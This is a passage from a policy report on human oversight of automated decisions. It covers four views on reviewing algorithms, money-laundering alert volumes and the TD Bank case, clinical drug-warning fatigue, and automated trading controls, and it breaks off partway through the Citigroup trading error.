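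Green proposes that agencies go through two stages before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. In the first, the agency writes a public justification. It must show that the use doesn't cross a "red line", meaning that it isn't a type of use Green thinks governments should ban outright, such as police facial recognition. It must then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy tests have shown the algorithm to be.

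Green would let an algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved reliable, and warns that too much human involvement could make these decisions worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, Green would have people decide without it. In mixed cases, people would decide by default and use the algorithm only where rigorous research shows that it helps them.

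An agency that wants people to oversee the algorithm must also show that they can do so effectively. Green suggests first running cheap experiments with members of the public to find obvious problems, and then with the professionals who will do the job. After launch, the agency should keep collecting data, for example on whether staff overrule the algorithm more often for one racial group than for another.

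In the second stage, the public or an elected body approves or rejects the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has done this for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must report on how they would use and govern the technology, and the council discusses the report in public before it votes. Under M-25-21, by contrast, an official inside the agency decides whether to accept the risk.

Institutional oversight can also be a rubber stamp. Ofqual's advisory group had no power, and when the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the grading algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement, according to the EDPS. Relins and Birks expect the same in policing, because suppliers want sales, police forces want to save time and ministers have promised efficiency. They warn that without somebody who can say no, review becomes a performance that "safety-washes"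 decisions made for other reasons.

Some who doubt the individual reviewer propose an independent regulator that can block a use of an automated system, suspend it later, demand new tests whenever the underlying model changes, and publish its methods so that outsiders can check them. They admit that no country has such a body. Still, an institution can spend weeks on one system, while a clerk has minutes for each case. The institution also leaves a written record that a journalist or a court can examine.

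Green demands evidence that human oversight works, but offers little evidence that public approval would stop a bad system. Regulators could also be overwhelmed. Creating a new use for general-purpose AI takes only a new written instruction, so a regulator that examined each use separately could soon have a backlog as unmanageable as a caseworker's. Relins and Birks would pause operational police use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed suitable tests. This would ease the regulator's workload, but it would also delay any benefits to victims and officers.

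### Removing the human check

Evidence that people overrule algorithms badly can support two opposite reforms. If judges make worse decisions when they overrule a risk score, a government could stop using the score or stop letting judges overrule it. Supporters of the fourth view favour ending the power to overrule wherever the algorithm has proved better than people.

1. The fair comparison is between the machine and the people who would otherwise do the work, not between the machine and perfection.
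2. On some tasks the machine makes measurably fewer mistakes.
3. On those tasks, a person who must approve each decision delays it, and may spoil more good decisions than they rescue bad ones.
4. Tests before launch, fixed limits, live monitoring and fast correction can contain the remaining errors.
5. For those tasks, the law should stop requiring a human check before each decision.

The third premise depends on arithmetic. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 200 errors. A reviewer fixes half of these but also wrongly overturns 2% of the 9,800 correct decisions. That removes 100 errors and adds 196, so the total rises from 200 to 296. In general, review reduces the number of errors only when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share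 of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. If the machine got 10% of decisions wrong, the same reviewer would cut the errors from 1,000 to 680. So a check that made sense when an organisation first installed its software can become harmful as the software improves, even if the reviewer gets no worse.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warn lawmakers against adding a person simply to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The combination can be as slow as a human and as inflexible as a machine. They want lawmakers to decide first which of many possible roles the person should play, and don't conclude that the person should be removed. This puts them closer to the supporters of redesign.

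The boldest defence of removing the check comes from the law professor Orly Lobel. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, observes that hundreds of bills and orders would restrict AI, while virtually none would require it where it has proved safer. She proposes a right to demand automation, and a duty to provide it, when it outperforms people. In some circumstances the law should even prohibit human intervention. She wants lawmakers to compare machines with people on six points:

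- how well each performs now, in accuracy, consistency, safety and speed
- how many people each can serve
- how far each can explain its decisions
- how easily others can trace its failures
- how much it is likely to improve
- who is liable when it goes wrong

This list is useful because people who object that algorithms are opaque rarely ask how well a loan officer could explain a hunch. Lobel also insists that safety and jobs be treated as separate issues. In 2023, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks, and he vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. Lobel supports the first veto, partly because a human override could make the trucks less safe, and says governments should deal with job losses through measures such as retraining and welfare.

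Her evidence is weaker than her conclusion. She cites a federal figure that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, but that doesn't show that a machine would avoid those crashes without causing others. Her best precedent comes from aviation, where aircraft may fly as little as 1,000 feet apart vertically if they have accurate instruments and are on autopilot. Pilots give up manual control but stay in the cockpit, so the rule supports supervised automation more than removing the supervisor. Some of her other examples are tools that assist people without replacing them, such as software that helps caseworkers investigate child abuse.

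Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues more cautiously that none of four possible grounds justifies a general right to have a human decide. The grounds are accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the need for individual and reasoned treatment, and wider effects on society. He would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". This right would cover fair procedure, privacy and equality as well as accuracy. He would not use machines to make ethical judgements or to assess qualities that nobody can measure well enough to predict.

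Insisting on human judgement can produce worse results. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using software that was very good at locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people decide where to dig, and it found far fewer defective pipes.

In *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, applies the argument to AI agents. He compares having a human approve each output to a British law of 1865 that made a man with a red flag walk 60 yards ahead of every motor vehicle. He would control AI with tests before launch, live monitoring, "circuit breakers" that halt a misbehaving system, and a quick way to contest and correct a decision. A second, different AI model could review the first. Palmer gives no data on how well any of this works, and two models trained on similar material might well make the same mistake.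 He accepts that a human who can hear the person affected should decide a small class of serious cases, but he objects to making that the default.

### The case nobody foresaw

When an organisation removes the human check, it also removes the person who might notice something the designers never considered. Huq describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing help after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Green, though sceptical of human oversight, cites an evaluation in Allegheny County which found that child-welfare staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Human checks work in some places, so an organisation can't assume that its own is useless.

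Supporters of removal can answer that Taylor was lucky, and that a safeguard that depends on an unusually conscientious official protects very few people. They would rather find the faulty matching rule and fix it for everyone. They can also keep people available for appeals, although appeals can add errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* describes a hypothetical school where mainly wealthy parents challenge their children's low grades, and fallible reviewers raise grades that were correct. The essay therefore recommends examining the tool's overall performance as well as individual complaints.

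Like audits of a whole process, this approach can miss a new kind of case, which the tests did not include and which may not trigger any alarm. The arithmetic above also counts all errors equally. If one of the 100 errors that the reviewer fixed would have killed somebody, and the 196 new ones each caused a day's delay, most people would keep the reviewer.

The "measurably better" standard is also hard to apply when the outcome can't be measured. A city can dig up a pipe to see whether it was defective, and trials of cancer screening can count the tumours each method finds, but nobody can check in the same way whether a family deserved a second chance. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle, and that relying on quantifiable data changes the nature of the decision. But they accept that humans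 often review algorithms badly, so their argument supports having a person make such decisions more strongly than it supports having a person check an algorithm's decisions.

### What each view predicts

The four views imply different answers to five practical questions: whether reviewers can keep up with the volume, whether people can control systems that act faster than they do, whether people keep the skill to take over, whether a sign-off changes anything, and whether a machine can safely replace the human. Few of the writers put their position in these terms, but their arguments suggest the following predictions.

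| | Redesign oversight | Limit automation | Oversight by institutions | Remove the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Volume** | Reviewers keep up if software sends them the right cases and managers keep workloads reasonable | Review gets worse once cases outrun staff, so the number of cases has to fall | Reviewers miss errors even with good tools, and audits of the whole system find more | Reviewing every case adds little beyond testing, monitoring and appeals |
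| **Speed** | Limits set in advance and a kill switch give people real control | People lose control of anything they can't follow, and slowing it down reduces harm | Testing before launch prevents more harm than staff watching live | Automatic stops work better than human ones, and waiting for approval causes harm |
| **Skill** | Training and regular practice preserve it | It survives only if people keep doing the work themselves | It fades despite the rule, and the operator still takes the blame | It fades, but this matters little where the machine handles failures safely by itself |
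| **Sign-off** | It changes outcomes if the reviewer has time, information and authority | It protects people when a professional has examined the case | It becomes a formality that shields the organisation | It causes delay, and overrides add more errors than they remove |
| **Substitution** | A person and a machine with well-chosen roles do better than either alone | Removing the person loses protection that tests may not reveal | It is acceptable for tasks that need little discretion, after public proof | The machine alone does as well as the pair, or better, where results are measurable |

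## Can reviewers keep up with the volume? Money-laundering alerts and drug warnings

Banks and hospitals have long used software to check huge numbers of routine events and pass the doubtful ones to a person. In banks, transaction monitoring software scans customers' payments for signs of crime, and analysts decide which alerts to report to the authorities. In hospitals, software checks each prescription for dangerous drug combinations, and the doctor decides whether to go ahead. Too many alerts at a bank produce a backlog because they can wait in a queue, while too many drug warnings use up a doctor's attention because each one interrupts treatment.

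### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are suspicious. Its software catches 90% of the suspicious payments and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That produces 900 real alerts and 9,990 false positives, or alerts about harmless payments. Only about 8% of the 10,890 alerts are real. If each alert takes 15 minutes to review, the bank needs about 389 analysts, each reviewing alerts for seven hours a day.

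The software is fairly accurate, but harmless payments outnumber suspicious ones by 999 to one, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more alerts than catching most of the suspicious ones. The share of payments that are suspicious is called the base rate, and people often forget it when they hear that a system is "90% accurate".

Better software helps, but it has to improve a great deal before most alerts are real.

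| Share of harmless payments flagged | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Analysts needed | Suspicious payments missed by the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,890 | 8% | 389 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 5,895 | 15% | 211 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,899 | 47% | 68 | 100 |

Halving the false-alarm rate saves 178 analysts, but 85% of the alerts are still false.

The same calculation works for any system that flags cases for review. Let *N* be the number of cases, *p* the share that are real problems, *s* the share of real problems that the system flags, and *q* the share of harmless cases that it flags.

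- Number of alerts: *A* = *N* × [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *q*]
- Share of alerts that are real: (*p* × *s*) ÷ [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *q*]
- Reviewers needed: *A* × *t* ÷ *h*, where *t* is the time per alert and *h* is the useful time in a reviewer's day

When real problems are rare, the workload depends almost entirely on *q*. If the bank's software caught 95% of suspicious payments instead of 90%, analysts would have only 50 more alerts to read.

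The table optimistically assumes that the bank can reduce false alarms without missing more crime. A bank can always get fewer alerts by raising the threshold at which the software flags a payment, but it will usually lose some genuine alerts too. If it halved its false alarms this way and the software then caught only 80% of suspicious payments, it would need 182 fewer analysts but miss 100 more suspicious payments every day.

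If the bank has only 200 analysts, they can review 5,600 alerts a day, and the backlog grows by 5,290 a day unless they cut each review to less than eight minutes. The bank could also eliminate the backlog by setting the software to monitor less activity.

### How TD Bank avoided alerts

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, did this for years. In October 2024 it reached plea agreements with the Justice Department. The same month, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces the money-laundering rules, imposed a record $1.3 billion penalty. TD admitted the facts in its plea agreements and neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.

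FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes a bank that let its staffing determine how much crime it looked for. Managers had to work within a "flat cost paradigm", and two of them cited keeping to it as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments. In 2018 more than 70,000 alerts were waiting for review, and analysts handled less than 60% within the bank's time limits. When a senior executive raised concerns in 2019, the global head of anti-money-laundering responded in part by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor".

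Managers also kept the number of alerts down by limiting what the software monitored. After auditors found that the software didn't cover every country the bank considered high-risk, managers approved only changes that wouldn't increase false positives, so staff could remove countries from the list but not add any. Adding all the high-risk countries to the rules for cash withdrawals would have raised monthly alerts by more than 250%. In 2020 the bank dropped a plan to include Zelle, a payment app, in some of its existing checks for terrorist financing because it would have produced too many alerts. The bank introduced a separate check in 2023.

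TD Bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* FinCEN says the bank failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

More software alone would not have solved TD's problem. When the bank tested a replacement system that covered far more payments, it estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff to handle the alerts. As analysts worked through their backlog, they also asked the bank to close more accounts, which lengthened the queue of closure requests. Until about the summer of 2019, only one member of the relevant team reviewed those requests for retail accounts. From 2018 to 2021, customers whose accounts were waiting to be closed received more than $5 billion.

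TD's managers made these choices to save money, so the case doesn't show that a well-funded bank would fail. TD nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024, once regulators were investigating. But the case does show how an organisation can appear to keep up with alerts when its software leaves some payments unchecked. Those payments generate no alerts, so they don't add to the backlog shown in every monthly report.

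### The push for more automation in banks

The penalty put pressure on other banks to automate, since no bank could have people check trillions of dollars of payments by hand. Other regulators have explicitly asked for AI. In September 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, issued a circular called *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Monitoring of Suspicious Activities*. It told banks with significant operations there to give "due consideration" to AI for this work. Each had to do a feasibility study, draw up a plan based on the results, and submit both with board approval by the end of March 2025. A board could in principle conclude that AI didn't suit its bank, but it would have had to explain this to a supervisor that had just called the technology more effective than the usual systems.

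The United States is using incentives to encourage banks to adopt AI. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. Under the proposal, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), FinCEN's director would consider whether a bank had used AI or other advanced tools effectively when deciding whether to take enforcement action. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), banks that experiment responsibly with new technology would not face extra enforcement risk solely for using it. Two Republican members of Congress want FinCEN to go further and fully empower banks to use AI throughout these programmes, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026). The rules were still a proposal in late October, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*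 (2026), and the Federal Reserve had published a matching proposal in July.

The American proposal also addresses the shortage of reviewers. Banks would give more attention to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones, and examiners would not second-guess reasonable choices about where that attention goes. Once a bank had set up its programme properly, regulators would take major action only for significant or systemic failures in running it. This would let a bank spend less time on alerts that rarely matter. It could also protect a bank like TD, which told a regulator that it hadn't monitored certain domestic payments because it considered them low-risk, and later could find no analysis to support this. FinCEN anticipates this problem and warns against "paper programs" that meet the rule's technical requirements without catching criminals. A bank would break the rule if its own tests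 showed that a type of customer was high-risk and it kept treating that type as low-risk.

### Which decisions people must make

The EU has a more specific rule about human control. Article 76 of Regulation 2024/1624 allows banks to adopt decisions from automated or AI processes on certain conditions (European Union, 2024). One condition is "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to take on, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to change how closely the bank checks a customer. The customer can also ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity. The regulation applies from 10 July 2027 (Nonnemann, *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*).

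This list doesn't include closing an alert. A bank could therefore argue that software may dismiss false alarms by itself, as long as a person decides whether to drop a customer. Under this reading, people would make the decisions where a mistake harms the customer most, and they would have far fewer decisions to make. The reading is harder to defend when the software wrongly dismisses an alert about a real criminal, who then stays a customer without anyone having decided that they should.

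The European Banking Authority, which writes rules for banks in the EU, takes a similar position. Its digital finance expert, Alain Otaegui, said in Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* that the technology to fully automate identity checks already exists, but that banks must keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". Keeping that minimum is much less work than reading every alert.

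FinCEN considers it essential that a named officer, based in the United States, be responsible for the whole programme. Under the proposal, this officer should be qualified, have real authority and not be overburdened with other work. TD had such an officer, but the officer didn't directly control the monitoring technology and generally didn't review changes to what it covered.

Some people object to the scale of monitoring itself. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority has consulted on guidelines for monitoring customers, including a section on automated controls. Privacy First (2026), a Dutch campaign group, replied that the EU must not become a "financial surveillance state". The complaint is serious partly because each false alarm can lead a stranger to examine an innocent customer's finances.

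### What is known about false alarms and AI triage

Public figures on false alarms are scarce, and most come from banks. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. This suggests that the 8% in the example above isn't unduly pessimistic, although the ratio doesn't give the exact share of false alerts, since a single report can cover several alerts and analysts sometimes dismiss real crimes. Police or prosecutors followed up a median of 4% of the reports, so banks learn little about which alerts were useful.

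Supervisors describe the same problem without quantifying it. The HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review of local banks, refers to "high volumes of false positive alerts". Part of the cause is that some banks had grouped their customers badly, so a threshold that suited one kind of customer produced false alarms about another and could leave riskier customers unmonitored.

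The review also describes a bank that uses a machine-learning model to triage alerts by giving each one a second risk score. Analysts review the high-risk alerts. The bank closes the low-risk ones automatically, has staff check a sample of them, and tracks the percentage of alerts that the model wrongly closes. HSBC says it cut false positives by about 60% with a system it developed with Google. In the example above, a cut of that size would reduce the number of analysts needed from 389 to 175, although more than 80% of the alerts would still be false.

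When a bank closes alerts automatically, it is hard to measure how many real ones it misses. Suppose the bank's model closes 7,000 of the 10,890 alerts, and 1% of the closed alerts, or 70, are real. Staff who checked a random 5% of the closed alerts would read 350 and expect to find three or four real ones. By chance they could easily find one or seven, so the bank might estimate that it misses anywhere from 20 to 140 suspicious payments a day. It would need to combine results from many days to know how well the model worked.

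The model may also learn the analysts' mistakes. An annex to the HKMA's (2024) circular lists earlier alerts and the results of any review among the data these systems usually use. If analysts have wrongly closed one type of case for years, a model trained on their decisions will treat it as harmless. A bank can't detect this by comparing the model's decisions with those of the same analysts, so it needs other evidence, such as cases that police later brought to its attention.

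### Drug warnings that doctors ignore

American hospitals adopted drug warnings partly because the government paid them to. From 2011, under a programme called Meaningful Use, a doctor could earn up to $44,000 from Medicare over five years for using electronic records. In the first stage, doctors had to enter medication orders electronically for more than 30% of patients who took any medicine, and keep automatic checks for allergies and drug interactions switched on. Medicare later cut payments to those who didn't take part. The programme increased automation but left the decision to the doctor.

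Doctors override most of these warnings, going ahead with the order anyway. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of the early research, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. High override rates are the best-known sign of alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings because most of them prove unimportant.

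Doctors are right to override many warnings, so a high override rate isn't necessarily bad. A patient may have taken the two flagged drugs together safely for years, or the doctor may already have planned extra blood tests. Researchers have therefore asked clinicians to read patients' records and judge whether each override was appropriate.

| Study | Setting | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
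|---|---|---|---|
| Nanji and colleagues (2014) | Outpatients | 53% | 53% |
| Nanji and colleagues (2018) | Hospital inpatients | 73% | About 60% |
| Wong and colleagues (2018) | Intensive care | Not the study's focus | 82% |

If the inpatient figures are representative, doctors accepted about 27 of every 100 alerts, rightly overrode 44 and wrongly overrode 29, slightly more than they accepted. The share of overrides that were appropriate varied widely by type of warning. Among outpatients, it was 92% for allergy warnings but 12% for warnings about doses for patients with poor kidney function. Doctors have good reason to distrust allergy warnings, because allergy lists often include old or mild reactions, but they may then distrust kidney warnings too.

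Wong and colleagues found that inappropriate overrides of drug warnings in intensive care were about six times as likely as appropriate ones to be linked to actual or potential harm from a drug.

The number of warnings seems to be part of the cause. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, studied 112 primary-care clinicians. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one, and they also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. But the researchers didn't find that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a new reminder, or that those with more work accepted fewer. This suggests that clinicians were reacting mainly to how many uninformative messages they saw. If so, a hospital can do more by removing useless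 warnings than by asking doctors to concentrate.

### What happens when hospitals cut the alerts

Several hospitals have tried this. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American teaching hospitals whose software used the same list of drug interactions. One sorted its warnings into tiers by severity, while the other showed them all the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of interrupting warnings at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. For the most severe interactions, the figures were 100% and 34%, but doctors at the hospital with tiers couldn't continue until they removed one of the drugs. The gap for moderate warnings, again 29% against 10%, is better evidence that sorting the warnings made doctors take them more seriously, though the hospitals could have differed in other ways.

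*The Effect of Computerised Decision Support Alerts Tailored to Intensive Care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024), a more recent randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, provides stronger evidence. Standard warnings about drug combinations are often unnecessary in intensive care because staff already monitor patients' hearts and blood continuously. The researchers had specialists identify which combinations were dangerous in that setting, then switched off the warnings for the rest. The units made the change at different times, in random order, so the researchers could compare units with and without it in the same period. Patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations when doctors saw fewer warnings. The trial measured prescriptions, not deaths or injuries, so the benefit to patients is probable but unproven.

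Forcing doctors to obey a warning is riskier. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, tested an almost unavoidable block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. Doctors dropped the second drug in 57% of cases, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. The two drugs usually shouldn't be combined, but the software couldn't identify the exceptions.

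### Why people miss rare targets

Reviewers can miss real cases even when they have enough time, because such cases are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. They showed volunteers pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, similar to X-rays of luggage, and asked whether each contained a tool. They varied only how often a tool was present.

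| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When tools were rare, people gave up sooner and began to answer "no" in less time than they typically needed to find a tool. This habit saves a lot of time and is sensible when the answer is nearly always "no", but it leads people to miss some of the few cases the search is meant to find. The effect differs from automation bias because the searchers had no machine recommendation to follow.

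Some of these misses may happen because people press the wrong button. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, and the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues replied the same year with *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, which found that the effect persisted in several variations of the task. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback did reduce the misses. An "undo" button would therefore probably help reviewers who click too hastily, but not those who never noticed the problem.

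Reading a customer's payment history is slower and more deliberate than glancing at a picture, so we can't apply these percentages directly to analysts. But they give a sense of how much analysts could miss. In the first example, about 8% of alerts were real. If analysts missed 16% of the real ones, as the volunteers did when one picture in ten contained a tool, they would dismiss 144 suspicious payments a day, more than the 100 the software misses.

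This changes the case for automatic triage. Suppose again that a model closes 7,000 alerts, including 70 real ones. The analysts are left with 3,890 alerts, of which 830, or 21%, are real. They would have caught 756 suspicious payments without triage, and would catch at least as many with it if they missed fewer than 9% of the real alerts instead of 16%. That seems possible, since real cases are now more common and the bank could spend some of the time it saves on longer reviews. But the staff who check the closed alerts are likely to miss more, because only 1% of those alerts are real. The bank could mix in known cases of money laundering, as airports do when they add pictures of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. This would keep the checkers attentive and also measure how much they miss.

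### What this means for the four views

The hospital trials support redesigning oversight. The Dutch doctors had the same training and authority as before, but they did better because their warnings had been chosen more carefully. Redesign is harder for banks. A hospital can ask specialists which drug combinations matter, but money launderers change their methods to avoid detection, so a bank that switches off a type of alert may give them a gap to use. Even much better tools would leave analysts reading mostly false alarms, and banks would still need enough analysts to share the work.

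Review gets worse when there are more cases than staff can handle, as those who would limit automation argue. But a bank that monitors only as many payments as its analysts can follow up will leave crimes undetected, as TD did. It would be better to monitor every payment, rank the alerts and state openly how many the staff can't review. The board can then see the shortage and decide whether to pay for more people.

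The TD case offers the best support for oversight by institutions. No analyst could have found the missing payments by reading alerts, because those payments never produced any. Finding them required comparing the bank's list of transactions with what the software covered. But institutions were slow to do this. FinCEN had penalised TD in 2013 for failing to report a fraud, the bank's annual assessments wrongly stated that the software covered certain domestic payments, and the gaps lasted for more than a decade. Audits can find errors that reviewers can't, if auditors test the system itself instead of relying on the bank's description of it.

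The evidence gives only limited support for removing the human check. Software can probably close the least risky alerts by itself, if the bank keeps measuring the software's errors. Letting it act on the remaining alerts is harder to justify, because most of them are false. Suppose the analysts in the first example clear 90% of the false alerts and wrongly dismiss 16% of the real ones. They would spare 8,991 innocent customers a day and miss 144 real cases. One missed case might matter far more than a needless report, but without analysts the bank would report or block thousands of innocent people every day. Something similar happened on a small scale in the American trial of the warfarin block, where software that was usually right delayed treatment for the patients who were exceptions.

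## Can people control systems that act faster than they can? Automated trading and instant payments

A money-laundering alert can wait until an analyst has time to read it, but trading software can send thousands of orders in the time it takes to open that alert. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to offer transfers that arrive within ten seconds. Regulators make firms set limits in advance for software to enforce, and don't expect a person to approve each order or transfer.

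### Limits set before the trade

In November 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted its market access rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. It has three main requirements.

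- The broker needs automatic controls that stop an order before it reaches the market if it would push a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also catch orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates.
- The broker must keep these controls in its own hands. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, a broker may hand specific regulatory controls to a client only if that client is also a broker, is better placed to run them and isn't trading for its own account.
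- The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

People therefore decide how much the firm may risk, and software applies that limit to every order. This is human-in-command oversight, although the rule predates the term.

The EU's technical standard for investment firms that trade by algorithm, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), is more detailed. The standard gives people and software separate jobs at each stage, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU.

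| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Runs in a test environment separate from live trading | Set limits on orders, positions and trading venues, and authorise the launch |
| Before each order | Blocks orders that are too large or outside a price range, and switches off a strategy after a set number of repetitions | Decide whether to switch the strategy back on |
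| During trading | Raises an alert within five seconds of a problem | The trader and an independent risk team watch in real time, and can use a kill switch to cancel any or all unexecuted orders at once |
| Every year | Handles twice its busiest volume of the past six months in a stress test | Assess the whole system, fix its faults, and send the report to auditors and senior managers |

A firm can send an order that its software has blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances. Risk staff must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, so a trader can't override the block alone.

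### Knight Capital: nobody stopped the software

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, faulty software ran for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

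Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS still contained an old feature, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

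In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers by mistake. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

The programme began on 1 August.

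1. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
2. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers worked properly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders.
3. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. The account mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where these came from.
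4. Technicians looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

By the end, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

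Staff can't be the main safeguard at this speed. Knight made about 1,500 trades a second, so even an alert that met the EU's five-second standard would have come after about 7,400 trades. The account for unmatched trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the orders. Unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so Knight probably passed the limit almost immediately.

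If unwanted positions grow at a rate *r* and staff take a time *T* to notice and stop them, the firm ends up with *r* × *T* of them. An automatic limit *L* keeps the total close to *L* however slowly people react. At Knight's average rate, stopping all trading after two minutes would have left the firm with about $300 million of unwanted positions instead of $6.65 billion. A kill switch would have been well worth having, but the positions would still have been about 150 times the $2 million limit.

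Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they entered SMARS, but the fault was inside it. No control compared the orders coming out with those going in. A price cap didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Knight's main tool for monitoring risk gave no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Yet one of Knight's trading groups had software that automatically shut down certain strategies when they lost too much, so the firm knew how to build such a control.

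The chief executive's certificate didn't help either. In March 2012 he signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not noticing that he should have certified that its controls did comply. Correct wording would probably have made no difference, because the reviews behind the certificate had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Nobody had considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data, but it fixed only the system involved and didn't check whether others could fail in similar ways.

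Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the market access rule.

### Citigroup: a trader clicked past 711 warnings

Ten years later, Citigroup's London trading firm had many of the automatic controls that Knight lacked. On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, one of its traders meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the morning minute by minute.

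A tool for building the order was unavailable, so the trader entered it by hand and typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit cost about $7,700. The trader then checked a field that normally shows the order's total value. But a data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right to the trader. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

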